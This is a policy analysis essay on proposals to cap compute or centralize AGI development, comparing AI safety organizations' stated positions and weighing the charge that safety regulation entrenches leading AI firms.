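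Voting weights would be fixed in advance. If each person had one vote instead, a country could gain power by increasing its population, perhaps with digital citizens. If each country had one vote, about 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. Fixed weights could become badly outdated, as Forethought admits. This is another reason for its condition that the whole arrangement be temporary.

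Forethought claims only that these features look better to someone who takes the world-government scenario seriously, not that they are desirable overall. Someone who expects competitors to catch up within a few months can reject that scenario, and therefore most of the case for these features.

### How Intelsat shared power

Intelsat shows how a dominant country and its allies once divided control of a new technology. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded it in 1964 under interim agreements. Each member's share of the vote was based on its expected use of the system. The United States started with 60.1% of the vote, and its share could never fall below 50.5%.

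Fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5% of the votes. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so the United States needed some European support. On budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% if members hadn't agreed after 60 days, so Europe couldn't block those decisions indefinitely. In practice, the members decided most things unanimously.

The interim agreements also ruled out separate regional systems. But the permanent agreements, in force from 1973, capped the American vote at 40% and created a procedure for setting up other systems. Regional competitors followed in the 1980s, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001. The Soviet Union had launched its own network in 1971, but it stayed small.

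So the strongest member did give up control, which is evidence in favor of temporary arrangements. But the United States had expected its technical lead to shrink, and it gave up later influence to get an agreement quickly. Forethought acknowledges that the United States may refuse to make the same trade if it expects its lead in AI to grow. Intelsat for AGI would renegotiate its terms by 2045 or within five years of building AGI, whichever came first, and the five-year deadline could fall when the leading member was most able to refuse.

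The proposed voting rule also limits the United States less than it appears to. Major decisions, such as the principles the AI follows and when to release it, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founding members. With 52% of the votes, the United States could block any of these decisions but would need other members' votes to pass one. The other eight founders' combined 15% would bring the total to 67%. But companies can buy nonvoting shares from the 23% reserved for later investors. If companies bought all 23% and only voting shares counted, the United States would have 52/77 of the vote, or 67.5%, enough to meet the two-thirds requirement alone. The only formal check left would be the required agreement of two thirds of the founders, which the draft treaty in the same note omits.

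Forethought adds physical safeguards for this reason. Leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centers, and the model weights would be encrypted and split among the founders. These safeguards might restrain the United States better than votes would if it seized the half of the computers on its territory. But if each leader could use the switches alone, any one of them could halt work that all the others wanted.

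### What exclusivity adds

The best argument for exclusivity is that it ends the race. A laboratory without competitors can pause, and Forethought thinks even a pause of a few months at the right moment could be hugely valuable. But this works only if the ban covers every country that could compete. Forethought leaves China out of the founding group because it presumes the United States wouldn't accept China as a member, so the likely result is a race between two large projects. Forethought thinks a project under the United Nations would be more likely to include China, but also harder to set up and more vulnerable to deadlock in the Security Council.

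Sharing the benefits doesn't require a monopoly, since the Oxford and Brussels designs would also share them. But the ban makes sharing more important, because countries that give up their own frontier research will want something in return. They would also have no other source of frontier AI if the laboratory broke its promises.

The arguments about security are more evenly balanced. As with a national project, a single site is easier to guard but a more valuable target, and having many member governments means more people to vet. Hausenloy and colleagues propose broad participation in the ban and narrow participation in the most advanced research. That would reduce leaks, but most members would be unable to see what the laboratory they support is doing. In an online discussion of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, one participant replied to concerns about leaks that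 some spread of the technology might be good because it reduces the concentration of power.

The lack of outside checks is the most serious objection to MAGIC. Its scientists would sign strict secrecy agreements and couldn't do similar work after leaving, and the ban would leave few independent experts with recent experience of frontier models. If the laboratory wrongly concluded that a model was safe, outsiders might not be able to tell. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety. Their alternative, a network of fewer than ten laboratories with independent scientific direction, would restore some criticism and some protection against a single bad decision. However, it would be less secure, and one authority would still decide whether any of the laboratories could continue.

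Giving the laboratory a monopoly therefore makes sense mainly if racing is the greatest danger and nearly every capable country would obey the ban. If either assumption is wrong, the monopoly brings few of its benefits but still carries most of its dangers.

### What it costs to compete

A laboratory without a monopoly has to keep up with companies that spend enormous sums. Abecassis and colleagues project that in 2028 the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion, up from about $500 million in 2025, and the leading cluster will cost $20.6 billion. They rely on five European "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. OpenAI alone had the equivalent of about 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, although each newer chip would be equivalent to more than one H100.

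They reply that DeepSeek and the French company Mistral came fairly close to the frontier for less money, and that the partnership could bet on new methods. They also note that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. But this count includes people who have moved to the United States, whom the partnership would have to recruit back.

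Leicht thinks a serious attempt would demand far more of these middle powers, countries with substantial resources but less power than the United States or China. Governments would have to pay for it, because the countries' capital markets are too small and being second-best offers too little profit to attract private investors. *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* gives his estimate as roughly $500 billion over four years, plus about $100 billion for every six months of delay. Without delays, that averages about $125 billion a year, around ten times the annual budget in the Brussels plan. Five American companies were expected to invest more than five times as much, over $700 billion, in 2026 alone, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency*.

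Besides providing money, members would have to withstand American pressure. Leicht expects the United States to press them over trade and security, and to offer individual countries data centers or exemptions from export controls in exchange for leaving. He doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, so he would start with the EU, Canada and Australia. Members would have to commit most of their money, staff and infrastructure in advance, in a way that made it hard to back out. Like the Oxford blueprint, the coalition would also depend on American chips.

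Leicht wrote his essay partly so that skeptics could read it as proof that the project is impossible. According to Reed, Leicht would rather have allies supply parts and data centers to the American industry in return for access to its models. The blogger guywj, in *The Future’s Not Set*, praises the essay but warns that it could become an argument for doing nothing.

A cheaper laboratory could still train researchers, run public services and protect its members if the United States cut off access again, as it did with Fable 5. But *A CERN for AI is a distraction push for an IAEA instead* predicts that a new laboratory would do little for safety and would stay two or three generations behind the leaders unless they pause. A laboratory that far behind would add a developer without making the frontier less concentrated. If it did catch up, concentration would fall, but the race that MAGIC was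 meant to end would have one more competitor.

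## Where AI safety organizations stand

Individual researchers wrote most of the plans for compute caps and joint laboratories, and their employers don't necessarily endorse those plans. The charge that AI safety advocates want concentrated power is about the whole field, so the policies its organizations have requested also matter.

The table below covers nine AI safety organizations and the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that works on innovation policy. An organization counts as supporting or opposing a measure only if it took that position in its own name. Papers by its staff are listed as their authors' views. "None found" means that no recommendation turned up, not that the organization refused to take sides. The cap column includes pauses and bans on superintelligence. A ban that applies to everyone isn't coded as a position on centralized development, because it leaves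 open whether one project might later work alone.

This rule excludes some well-known papers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would stop dangerous training runs by restricting access to chips. One of its eight authors works at PauseAI, but that doesn't make the paper PauseAI's policy.

### Groups that want a limit

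ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes requiring a license to train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, to operate a data center above 10^17 operations per second (roughly 100 H100s), or to build applications on a licensed model. Data center operators would have to track their hardware and identify their customers. The regulator could delete AI systems and seek criminal penalties if a developer broke its prohibitions, including one on AI that improves other AI.

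By 2026 ControlAI also wanted a worldwide ban on superintelligence. Writing for the organization in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour say that countries should inspect one another to make sure nobody builds it. They oppose an American ban on new data centers because companies could improve their algorithms or build abroad instead. The international agreement they propose would take effect only after enough countries had joined.

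PauseAI (2024) wants a treaty against training general-purpose models more powerful than GPT-4 unless someone can guarantee their safety. The ban would cover models that exceed 10^25 FLOP of training compute or 10^12 weights, or that are expected to exceed GPT-4's capabilities. An international agency would also have to approve training runs above a lower size, such as PauseAI's example of 1 billion weights. Training a model of that size on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP, or a little over $200 of chip time at the prices used earlier, so the example, taken literally, would require international approval for some student class projects.

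PauseAI treats the pause as a way to prevent catastrophe. *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* (da Rui and Fournes, 2026) says the organization would back a better way if one emerged, but that a movement needs one clear demand. The table doesn't cover PauseAI US because it is a separate organization.

The Future of Life Institute also wants a ban on superintelligence. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists supporters as different as the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the former Trump strategist Steve Bannon. The institute's position on centralized development is less clear. In 2024 it described a "CERN for AI" and a compute-monitoring agency, but it did not necessarily recommend either. It also wants an international agreement that keeps AI's benefits from concentrating in a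 few places, which could be compatible with one laboratory or many.

The AI Futures Project's Plan A is easier to code, because the AI Futures Project calls it a recommendation. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan would spread power across more companies and countries. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project added four tentative options for the United States alone:

- Companies would temporarily stop improving their frontier models.
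- Companies would spend at least 70% of their compute on serving outside customers and 25% on safety research that they publish, leaving 5% for everything else.
- Companies could automate AI research only with models that had finished training at least nine months earlier.
- The government would limit the risk each company may create, as estimated by outside assessors, perhaps to a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month.

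A monthly limit of 1% would still allow a risk of about 11% over a year. The project recommends choosing only one of the two middle options and describes all four as less developed than Plan A, so the table relies on Plan A.

The coding rule is probably too strict for MIRI. It treats the agreement as the view of Scher and colleagues, the four researchers named on it, even though MIRI publishes the agreement and a summary on its own website. The researchers call the agreement an end goal that governments could reach in stages, and they acknowledge that the political will for it doesn't exist yet.

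### Groups that focus on chips or take no position

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the Center for AI Safety's advocacy arm, focuses on keeping American chips from unauthorized users. In March 2025, it asked for devices that verify where advanced chips are, and for licensing and notification rules for chips under export control. A year later, it endorsed the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require location checks without giving anyone a way to switch the chips off. The fund cited an estimate that smugglers diverted 140,000 advanced chips to China in 2024. None of these measures would require an American company to get permission for a training run.

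In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) from the Institute for Progress support compute monitoring and tighter chip export controls. They leave broader regulation of developers out of scope.

GovAI, which researches how to govern AI, says its research blog posts represent their authors' views. In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues write that governing compute is promising but could entrench powerful companies and authoritarian governments, and that some things are better left ungoverned.

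The Institute for Law & AI also publishes research under its authors' names. *New AI safety treaty paper out* cites a 2023 review of proposed international AI institutions by Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos, which the institute published under its earlier name, the Legal Priorities Project. A review of this kind can describe a world laboratory without recommending one. Forethought's authors have written both an analysis that leans against a single Western project and a design for an allied consortium, so neither should count as the organization's policy.

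| Organization | Monitoring | Licensing | Cap, pause or ban | Centralized development | Document and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI | Authors see promise | None found | None found | None found | Heim and colleagues, 2024 |
| Institute for Law & AI | None found | None found | None found | None found | Maas and Villalobos, 2023 |
| Forethought | None found | None found | None found | Authors lean against one Western project | Hadshar and Davidson, 2024 |
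| AI Futures Project | Supports | None found | Supports | Opposes | AI Futures Project, July 2026 |
| MIRI | Authors support | Authors support | Authors support | None found | Scher and colleagues, November 2025 |
| ControlAI | Supports | Supports | Supports | None found | ControlAI, undated; Leahy and Alfour, 2026 |
| PauseAI | Supports | Supports | Supports | Opposes control by one company or country | PauseAI, October 2024; da Rui and Fournes, 2026 |
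| Future of Life Institute | Unclear | None found | Supports | Unclear | Hardin, March 2026; "CERN for AI" description, 2024 |
| Center for AI Safety | Supports | Supports for controlled chips | None found | None found | Center for AI Safety Action Fund, March 2025 and March 2026 |
| Institute for Progress | Authors support | Authors support for controlled chips | Authors undecided | Authors wary of concentrated power | Fist and colleagues, August 2026 |

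### How common each position is

Four of the ten organizations support monitoring in their own names, and researchers at three others favor it or think it is promising. No organization in the table opposes it.

Support for some kind of limit is just as common, with four organizations and MIRI's researchers in favor, so the field wants more than information. But the limits differ. Among the organizations that ask for a limit in their own names, only PauseAI defines it in FLOP. ControlAI also uses a FLOP figure, 10^25, but as the threshold above which a developer would need a license. ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute want to ban superintelligence, and Plan A mainly limits what models can do.

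The Center for AI Safety, ControlAI and PauseAI support licensing, but the Center for AI Safety's proposal covers chips under export control. Only ControlAI and PauseAI call, as organizations, for training runs to require official approval. MIRI's researchers also call for this, but not on MIRI's behalf.

No organization in the table clearly supports centralized development in its own name. Two oppose it in some form, though PauseAI's objection to control by a single company or country might not extend to an international laboratory. ControlAI's licensing plan would still create strong central control, since its regulator could deny any developer a license.

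Ten organizations are too few for percentages to mean much, and they don't have equal influence. PauseAI, for example, spent less than $600,000 in its first three years, and its largest protest drew 300 people. A count of organizations also misses researchers, funders and officials who may prefer a single project but have never published a policy under an organization's name.

### What has changed since 2023

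The Future of Life Institute has taken a stricter position since March 2023, when it asked laboratories in an open letter to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It now wants a ban with no fixed end date, though on a more advanced kind of AI.

The people behind ControlAI have changed their position most clearly on who should be exempt from a limit. In 2023, Miotti co-wrote the proposal for an exclusive international laboratory. The draft treaty in Wasil's post *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* left the laboratory out. One reader argued that an exemption would be a very bad idea, because if nobody knows how to build AGI safely, it doesn't matter whether OpenAI, an army or an international body builds it. ControlAI's 2026 position is consistent with that argument, though the organization may still accept joint research on weaker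 systems.

The proposed FLOP limits have changed less than the goals. The 2023 proposal for an exclusive laboratory would have banned training above 10^24 FLOP elsewhere, and MIRI's researchers chose the same limit two years later. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, as MIRI's researchers assume, the later limit is more permissive because it allows a model that would have needed about nine times as much compute in 2023.

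### The One Ring comparison

Some of the strongest objections to a single project come from people who work on AI safety. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular in the field, compares such a project to the One Ring in J. R. R. Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*, which lets its owner dominate everyone else but eventually corrupts even an owner who uses it for good.

Part of the argument would apply even if the project's leaders were kind. A project strong enough to take over the world would deprive everyone else of a say in the future and leave them at its mercy. The post compares them to slaves with a benevolent master, who may treat them well but can stop at any time.

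The rest of the argument is that people behave well partly because they depend on others who are about as powerful as they are. The leaders of a dominant project would no longer face that pressure, and the project would attract people who wanted to control it. The author also doubts that anyone can reliably pick leaders who would behave well without that pressure. The author thinks that, with today's methods, nobody should give complete power to an AI system or a human.

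An international coalition would be better than a single company or country, but its members' citizens might not have time to approve it if AI was improving quickly. Having several projects would reduce the danger more, although they might collude, and even three would leave power very concentrated. Another option is a single project that trains the strongest models and licenses them to many companies. The companies could compete for customers, but whoever granted the licenses would still have power over all of them.

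The post is deliberately one-sided. It acknowledges that a single project might be unavoidable, or even the best option, since separate projects could find it harder to agree on safety standards. But it argues that people who choose a single project should at least recognize its problems.

This argument is weaker against a compute cap that exempts no laboratory. An agency that enforces such a cap can prevent others from building AGI, but it has no AGI with which to rule them. It could still abuse its veto, and the argument would apply in full if the agency's members later exempted a project of their own.

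### Whether the field seeks power

In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, Ngo (2024) raised a different concern. He called the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking," meaning that it tends to act in ways that greatly increase its power. He didn't claim that its members are selfish or that their strategies are mistaken. Ngo worked at OpenAI at the time but was writing in a personal capacity.

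Ngo's examples include raising large sums of money, gaining influence in governments and companies, and preferring job applicants who worry about AI risk. They also include trying to control how people shape AI's values and keeping research or model weights secret. Every advocacy group does some of this, but Ngo thinks the AI safety community does more of it than most. Its members care strongly about results, recruit mainly among elites, and often believe that the rest of the world will act too late without a centralized plan.

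Outsiders can't easily tell whether people who seek power have good motives, so they often judge a policy by who gains from it. Ngo thinks this habit led to some of the criticism of closed models and billionaire funding, and to the rise of a movement for faster, open-source AI. He warns of a loop in which the AI safety field tries to control others, they resist, and the resistance convinces the field that it needs more control. He recommends informing the public, building institutions that keep power from concentrating, and caring more about whether decision-makers are competent than whether they already worry about AI. He also thinks people in the field should stop seeing it as their job to ensure that everything goes well.

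Ngo's post helps explain why a modest reporting rule can look like a bid for power, especially if its supporters also hope to advise the office that receives the reports. It isn't evidence that the field wants centralized development, because none of his examples is a compute policy. He gives plausible reasons for his comparison with other advocacy groups, but no measurements.

Several readers disputed Ngo's description. One thought it fit the AI alignment community around San Francisco better than the wider field, which also includes academics such as Yoshua Bengio. Another argued that OpenAI was seeking far more power than its critics and that Ngo should have said more about it. Ngo had briefly acknowledged that AI companies are also strongly power-seeking. A later reviewer accepted his factual claims but gave the post a score of zero, arguing that American politics would polarize AI safety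 once it became prominent, however cooperative its advocates were.

### The Institute for Progress criteria

More than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 asking the US government to help develop ways to pace automated AI research. The Institute for Progress responded in August with five criteria for policies that the government could adopt now:

1. Cover only AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm.
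2. Slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible.
3. Cost little, or bring other benefits, even if automated AI research never becomes dangerous.
4. Don't systematically disadvantage more cautious companies and countries.
5. Don't create a regulatory apparatus that people are likely to misuse, for example by concentrating power in a few companies.

The same paper lists concentrated power as a risk of doing nothing. A company that automated its research might keep models far stronger than any it sold, and use them for economic advantage, cyberattacks or persuasion. This concern is therefore a reason for some government action and for caution about which kind.

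Fist and colleagues make 23 recommendations that would give the government more information without giving it authority over who may train AI models domestically. These include raising the budget of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to at least $84 million a year, building a data center whose use others could fully verify, and having intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor compute. Fist and colleagues don't test a broader licensing law against their criteria, and they are unsure whether the benefits of pacing AI development outweigh its downsides.

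Some of the recommendations may conflict with the fifth criterion. The center could pay for compute for safety teams at frontier companies, which might help those companies more than their smaller competitors. Stronger controls on chipmaking equipment would also help keep the supply chain in the hands of the United States and its allies. The criterion's example is concentration of power in companies, so it is less clear how it applies to concentration among countries.

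### Why some would accept the risk

Supporters of caps often reply that power will concentrate without caps. Leahy and Alfour quote an AI company's chief executive's warning that AI companies might use AI to seize power from governments. On this view, leaving the companies alone may let one of them become the ruler that critics of regulation fear.

The AI Futures Project responded to the more specific worry that the United States and China might begin Plan A and then switch to a more authoritarian version. It replied that governments could do the same with other plans, and that Plan A at least puts frontier AI in the hands of more companies and countries and lets the public see more of what they do. The project was also willing to drop the plan's ban on open model weights and to let many more customers use AI without anyone keeping their data. This is a good reply to someone who prefers another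 global agreement, but it is less convincing to someone who prefers a reporting law, which would give an authoritarian government much less to exploit.

The case for a single project also depends on what would happen without it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) includes both monitoring and a joint project in one plan. It combines approval requirements for risky training, reports on data center use and an international agency with a US-led project that would carry out frontier training for America and its allies. The paper argues that the joint project could have significant advantages over one led by a big technology company or a particular state. This argument is strong if one such company or state would otherwise win outright, but it makes the wrong comparison if several companies would remain close competitors.

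A commenter on Ngo's post went further, and thought that neither broader legitimacy nor more competent officials would be enough and that the field would need something closer to its own people in power. Another participant replied that only a mistaken estimate of the chance of doom could force anyone to that conclusion. Both may be reasoning correctly from their own estimates, since a person who thinks catastrophe is nearly certain will accept remedies that would otherwise seem reckless. The One Ring post had raised a related concern, that people might do terrible things and justify them to themselves as "safer."

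## The charge that AI safety rules serve the largest firms

Although AI safety organizations mostly don't ask for a monopoly, the rules they ask for could protect the companies that are already ahead. Economists call this regulatory capture. George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the classic account, treats regulation as something that industries want and politicians supply in exchange for votes and money. An industry may want subsidies, fixed prices, limits on substitutes for its products or barriers to new competitors. It often gets them because its members have far more at stake than anyone else. For example, if a rule costs 100 million customers a dollar each and gives five firms $20 million each, the firms will lobby for it and few customers will bother to fight it.

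Regulatory capture can occur without a merger. Stigler's examples included the Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided which airlines could fly between American states and had not let any new major airline start since the board's creation in 1938. The existing airlines remained separate companies, and an index of their market shares would not have shown the problem because it leaves out airlines that never got permission to fly.

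The economist Bruce Yandle added sincere advocates to the theory in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). His example was laws that closed liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported them on moral grounds, while bootleggers gained a day without legal competition. The two groups never had to meet, and a politician could please the bootleggers while quoting the Baptists. Showing that AI safety advocates are sincere therefore doesn't answer the charge, because sincere advocates are already part of Yandle's model. But the advocates could still be right about the risks even if the rules benefit large firms.

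Applied to AI, the charge has four premises:

- The leading firms support the rules.
- The rules burden their rivals more than they burden the leaders.
- Officials depend on the leading firms for expertise.
- Safety advocates supply the public justification.

A weaker version of the charge does not need the first premise, since firms may fight a law, lose, and then gradually win over the agency that enforces it.

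### The argument between Sacks and Amodei

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, has accused Anthropic of regulatory capture since 2025. He repeated the accusation in August 2026 on *All-In*, a podcast he cohosts, saying that the company uses fear of AI to win strict rules that only it can easily follow (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). His guest, the investor Gavin Baker, said he had heard that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thought Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic called this nonsense.

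Amodei answered on X that whether regulation leads to capture depends on its content. He wrote that Anthropic tries to design proposals that slow frontier companies and help smaller ones, and pointed to exemptions for firms with low revenue, low training costs or less capable models. He conceded that AI tends to concentrate economic power because it needs so much compute, but he thought this was very different from leaving only one or a few companies.

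Sacks replied that a testing agency would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the American motor vehicle offices known for slow lines. He said models would wait in queues for approval and the United States would fall behind China. He added that frontier AI was "too powerful to centralize".

That reply is partly a different argument, because a queue that holds back the whole American industry also holds back Anthropic. The queue supports the charge of capture only if it hurts newcomers more, which it might. Kahn reports that Anthropic's annual revenue was running at about $65 billion, so it would take in about $16 billion from its existing models and services during a three-month wait. A start-up that spends $30 million a month and has nothing to sell would lose $90 million over the same period.

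Kahn defends regulation by pointing out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its many rules for them. This isn't very reassuring, since a restaurant costs almost nothing compared with a frontier model. His other example, the car industry, is a closer comparison. He concedes that it is somewhat concentrated but doesn't think regulation is the main reason.

### Which companies backed which rules

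If AI safety rules served the largest firms, one would expect those firms to support them and newcomers to oppose them, but nearly the reverse happened in 2024 with California's SB 1047, the best-known AI safety bill in the United States. The bill would have required safety plans from developers of models that used more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million to train. Most of the leading firms opposed it, including OpenAI, Google and Meta. Elon Musk, whose company xAI was then a newcomer, supported it.

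Anthropic took a middle position. It asked for amendments, and the legislature made several of them, including dropping a proposed new state agency. Anthropic then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but he vetoed it. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei still describes his feelings about the bill as mixed. He worried that legislators would set fixed requirements too early. He writes that in Anthropic's own safety policy, requirements that turn out to matter very little can take up 95% of the effort. If this episode was capture, it weakened the proposed rules rather than raising barriers to entry.

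The companies also disagreed about whether states should regulate AI. In 2025, OpenAI asked the federal government to shield developers from state AI laws. Amodei opposed a ten-year moratorium on such laws, calling it "far too blunt", according to Semafor's *CEO of Anthropic warns against AI deregulation*. He wanted a national rule requiring leading firms to disclose their safety policies. Anthropic later supported the disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois.

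Political donations have followed the same split. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz helped fund Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes strict state AI laws. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side. Stigler's theory works best when an industry has a common interest, but Anthropic and OpenAI's president were funding efforts to defeat each other's allies.

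They agreed on more by the summer. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* that Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind published separate plans within five weeks. All three called for outsiders to test frontier models before release and for a single body that could set standards and restrict access to dangerous models. They differed on how much power the government should have. Amodei would give it the most, through a federal agency that could block a release.

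On September 29, President Trump and executives from six companies, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the chip designer Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The signatories promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so it can't keep a competitor out of the market. That could change if Congress copies standards that the largest companies wrote for themselves.

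The premise that leading firms support the rules was mostly false in 2024 and is much closer to true now. Regulatory capture is one possible explanation. Another is that the companies' models had become more dangerous, and a third is that after June a company could reasonably prefer a defined testing law to surprise letters from the Commerce Department.

### Who would carry the burden

Anthropic's June framework would exempt nearly every small developer. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, it would cover only companies that train models above 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. A run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $19 million at the rental price used earlier, so in practice coverage depends on the financial tests.

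The spending test closes the gap that the state laws leave for rich laboratories with no product to sell. But such a laboratory is also one of the most likely challengers to Anthropic, and it would take on the full duties before its first sale. Waiting for approval could cost it much more than the paperwork, which would probably be a small expense on a billion-dollar budget.

A firm can also gain from a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its competitors more, which economists call raising rivals' costs. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) committed Anthropic to "embedded evaluators", outside experts with the same kind of access as employees, and called on governments to require this of other frontier companies. Such a law would cost Anthropic little extra, because it has already started. OpenAI made the same commitment, so the new costs would fall mainly on companies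 like Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, rather than on the start-ups that Sacks says he wants to protect.

In the essay, Amodei also proposes that AI companies in democratic countries agree to limit the rate of progress, which he says would give safety work more time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A suspicious reader will think this describes a cartel. Amodei acknowledges that some coordination would need government support for legal reasons. His reasoning is sound but incomplete. A company that slows down alone may lose its customers to a less careful one, but a joint slowdown also lets the leading companies keep their positions.

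Amodei's proposal of November 30 would also preserve the gaps between the leading companies, but it would help smaller ones catch up. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors. If every frontier company waits 90 days, one that is three months behind stays three months behind. Smaller companies would be exempt and could use their best models immediately. This exemption supports Amodei's claim that he wants to favor smaller competitors, though they would lose it once they reached the frontier.

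### Who has the expertise

Amodei models his AI regulator on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. The FAA has long let manufacturers' employees do much of the certification work, partly because it doesn't have enough engineers. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and congressional investigators concluded that the agency had delegated too much to Boeing. The comparison therefore supports the premise about expertise, but the danger it illustrates is lax oversight of a large firm.

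Most experts in the main study of regulatory capture in AI worried about it too. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and three co-authors interviewed 17 AI policy specialists about what capture would look like in the United States, which companies were seeking influence, and how. Agenda-setting, or influencing what policymakers discuss, came up in 15 interviews, lobbying and other advocacy in 13, influence over academics in 10, and control of information in nine.

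The interviewees mainly worried that capture would produce no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that stressed some goals at the expense of others. The third could fit the charge, for example if attention to catastrophes crowded out competition policy, but the first two are close to the opposite of what Sacks fears. The study is limited because its counts show how many experts mentioned a method, not how often it works, and because 17 people whom the researchers chose can't represent the whole field. The interviews also took place before any of the 2026 proposals.

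Amodei would let either a government agency or licensed private organizations test the models. Two California bills address the private option. SB 813 would have let the state license private bodies to certify AI systems, and early versions gave certified developers some protection in lawsuits. A developer could then have chosen the most lenient certifier and still received that protection. AB 1405 addresses part of this problem by requiring AI auditors to register with the state and giving people a way to report auditors' misconduct. The leading developers' positions on these two bills are much less clear than their positions on SB 1047, so the bills are better evidence of how regulatory capture could happen than of who wants it.

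Critics also doubt that the evaluators would be independent. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) claims that Anthropic's founders and investors have financial ties to, and friendships with, the groups that would do the auditing. The article is partisan and doesn't show that any of these ties changed an evaluation. Still, a regulator shouldn't have to trust that they never will. A law could bar auditors from taking money from a developer they assess and let the agency choose which auditors assess each developer.

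METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, recently reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. This finding is weak evidence for or against METR's independence. Anthropic might not have welcomed it just after calling for a slowdown, but it also supports Amodei's argument that AI is speeding up its own development.

The evaluators may not get enough access to do their job. Zvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies have given them less access than promised, partly to protect trade secrets. He also notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's law and keeps another as its actual policy. He expects companies could game any required risk report if they wanted to.

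The choice of rule affects how much expertise officials need. Amodei would rather block models that pass certain capability levels without matching safety improvements than limit research compute. Auditors could enforce a compute limit mostly by counting chip-hours and checking how companies label them. Enforcing Amodei's rule requires judging how capable a model is and whether its safeguards are good enough, and the people who know most about this are the companies' own employees. He would have a qualified agency set the levels, but the agency would have to hire those people or rely on their employers.

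### OpenAI's limit on superintelligence

Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* within hours of Amodei's November essay. It favors continued competition, which it says "helps prevent a concentration of power", and limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improved, but a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, beginning with the ability of people to monitor what the model is doing. Altman called this "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

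The statement doesn't say who would enforce the limits. Unenforced limits can't shut anyone out, but they can't restrain OpenAI either. If Congress took the statement as a reason to wait, the result would be the weak regulation that Wei's experts feared.

OpenAI suggests perplexity as a measure for the thresholds. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. But the number also depends on how the developer divides text into tokens. Suppose two models give the same passage a total probability of 10^-1000, but one divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250. The first has a perplexity of 10 and the second about 6.3 (10^0.8), although they predicted the passage equally well.

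OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that different laboratories' figures are hard to compare, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Regulators could fix this particular problem by measuring per character on a shared set of texts. They would still have to choose the texts, and a company that helped choose them could gain an advantage by influencing which models crossed the threshold first, even if its technical advice sounded neutral.

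### What the safety advocates supply

Safety advocates supply much of the justification for these rules, and Amodei cites the same dangers that they do. But the advocates often want more than the companies do. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei's November 2026 essay, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland, who favors a pause, replied the next day that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress.

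Yandle's model can accommodate this disagreement. Bootleggers want liquor stores closed on Sunday, but they don't want everyone to stop drinking. A company that seeks protection should likewise support the parts of the safety program it can live with and reject the part that would end its business, and Anthropic does both. Amodei instead explains the company's position by arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that careful developers can make it safe. Both explanations predict the same position on a pause, so that position isn't evidence for one over the other.

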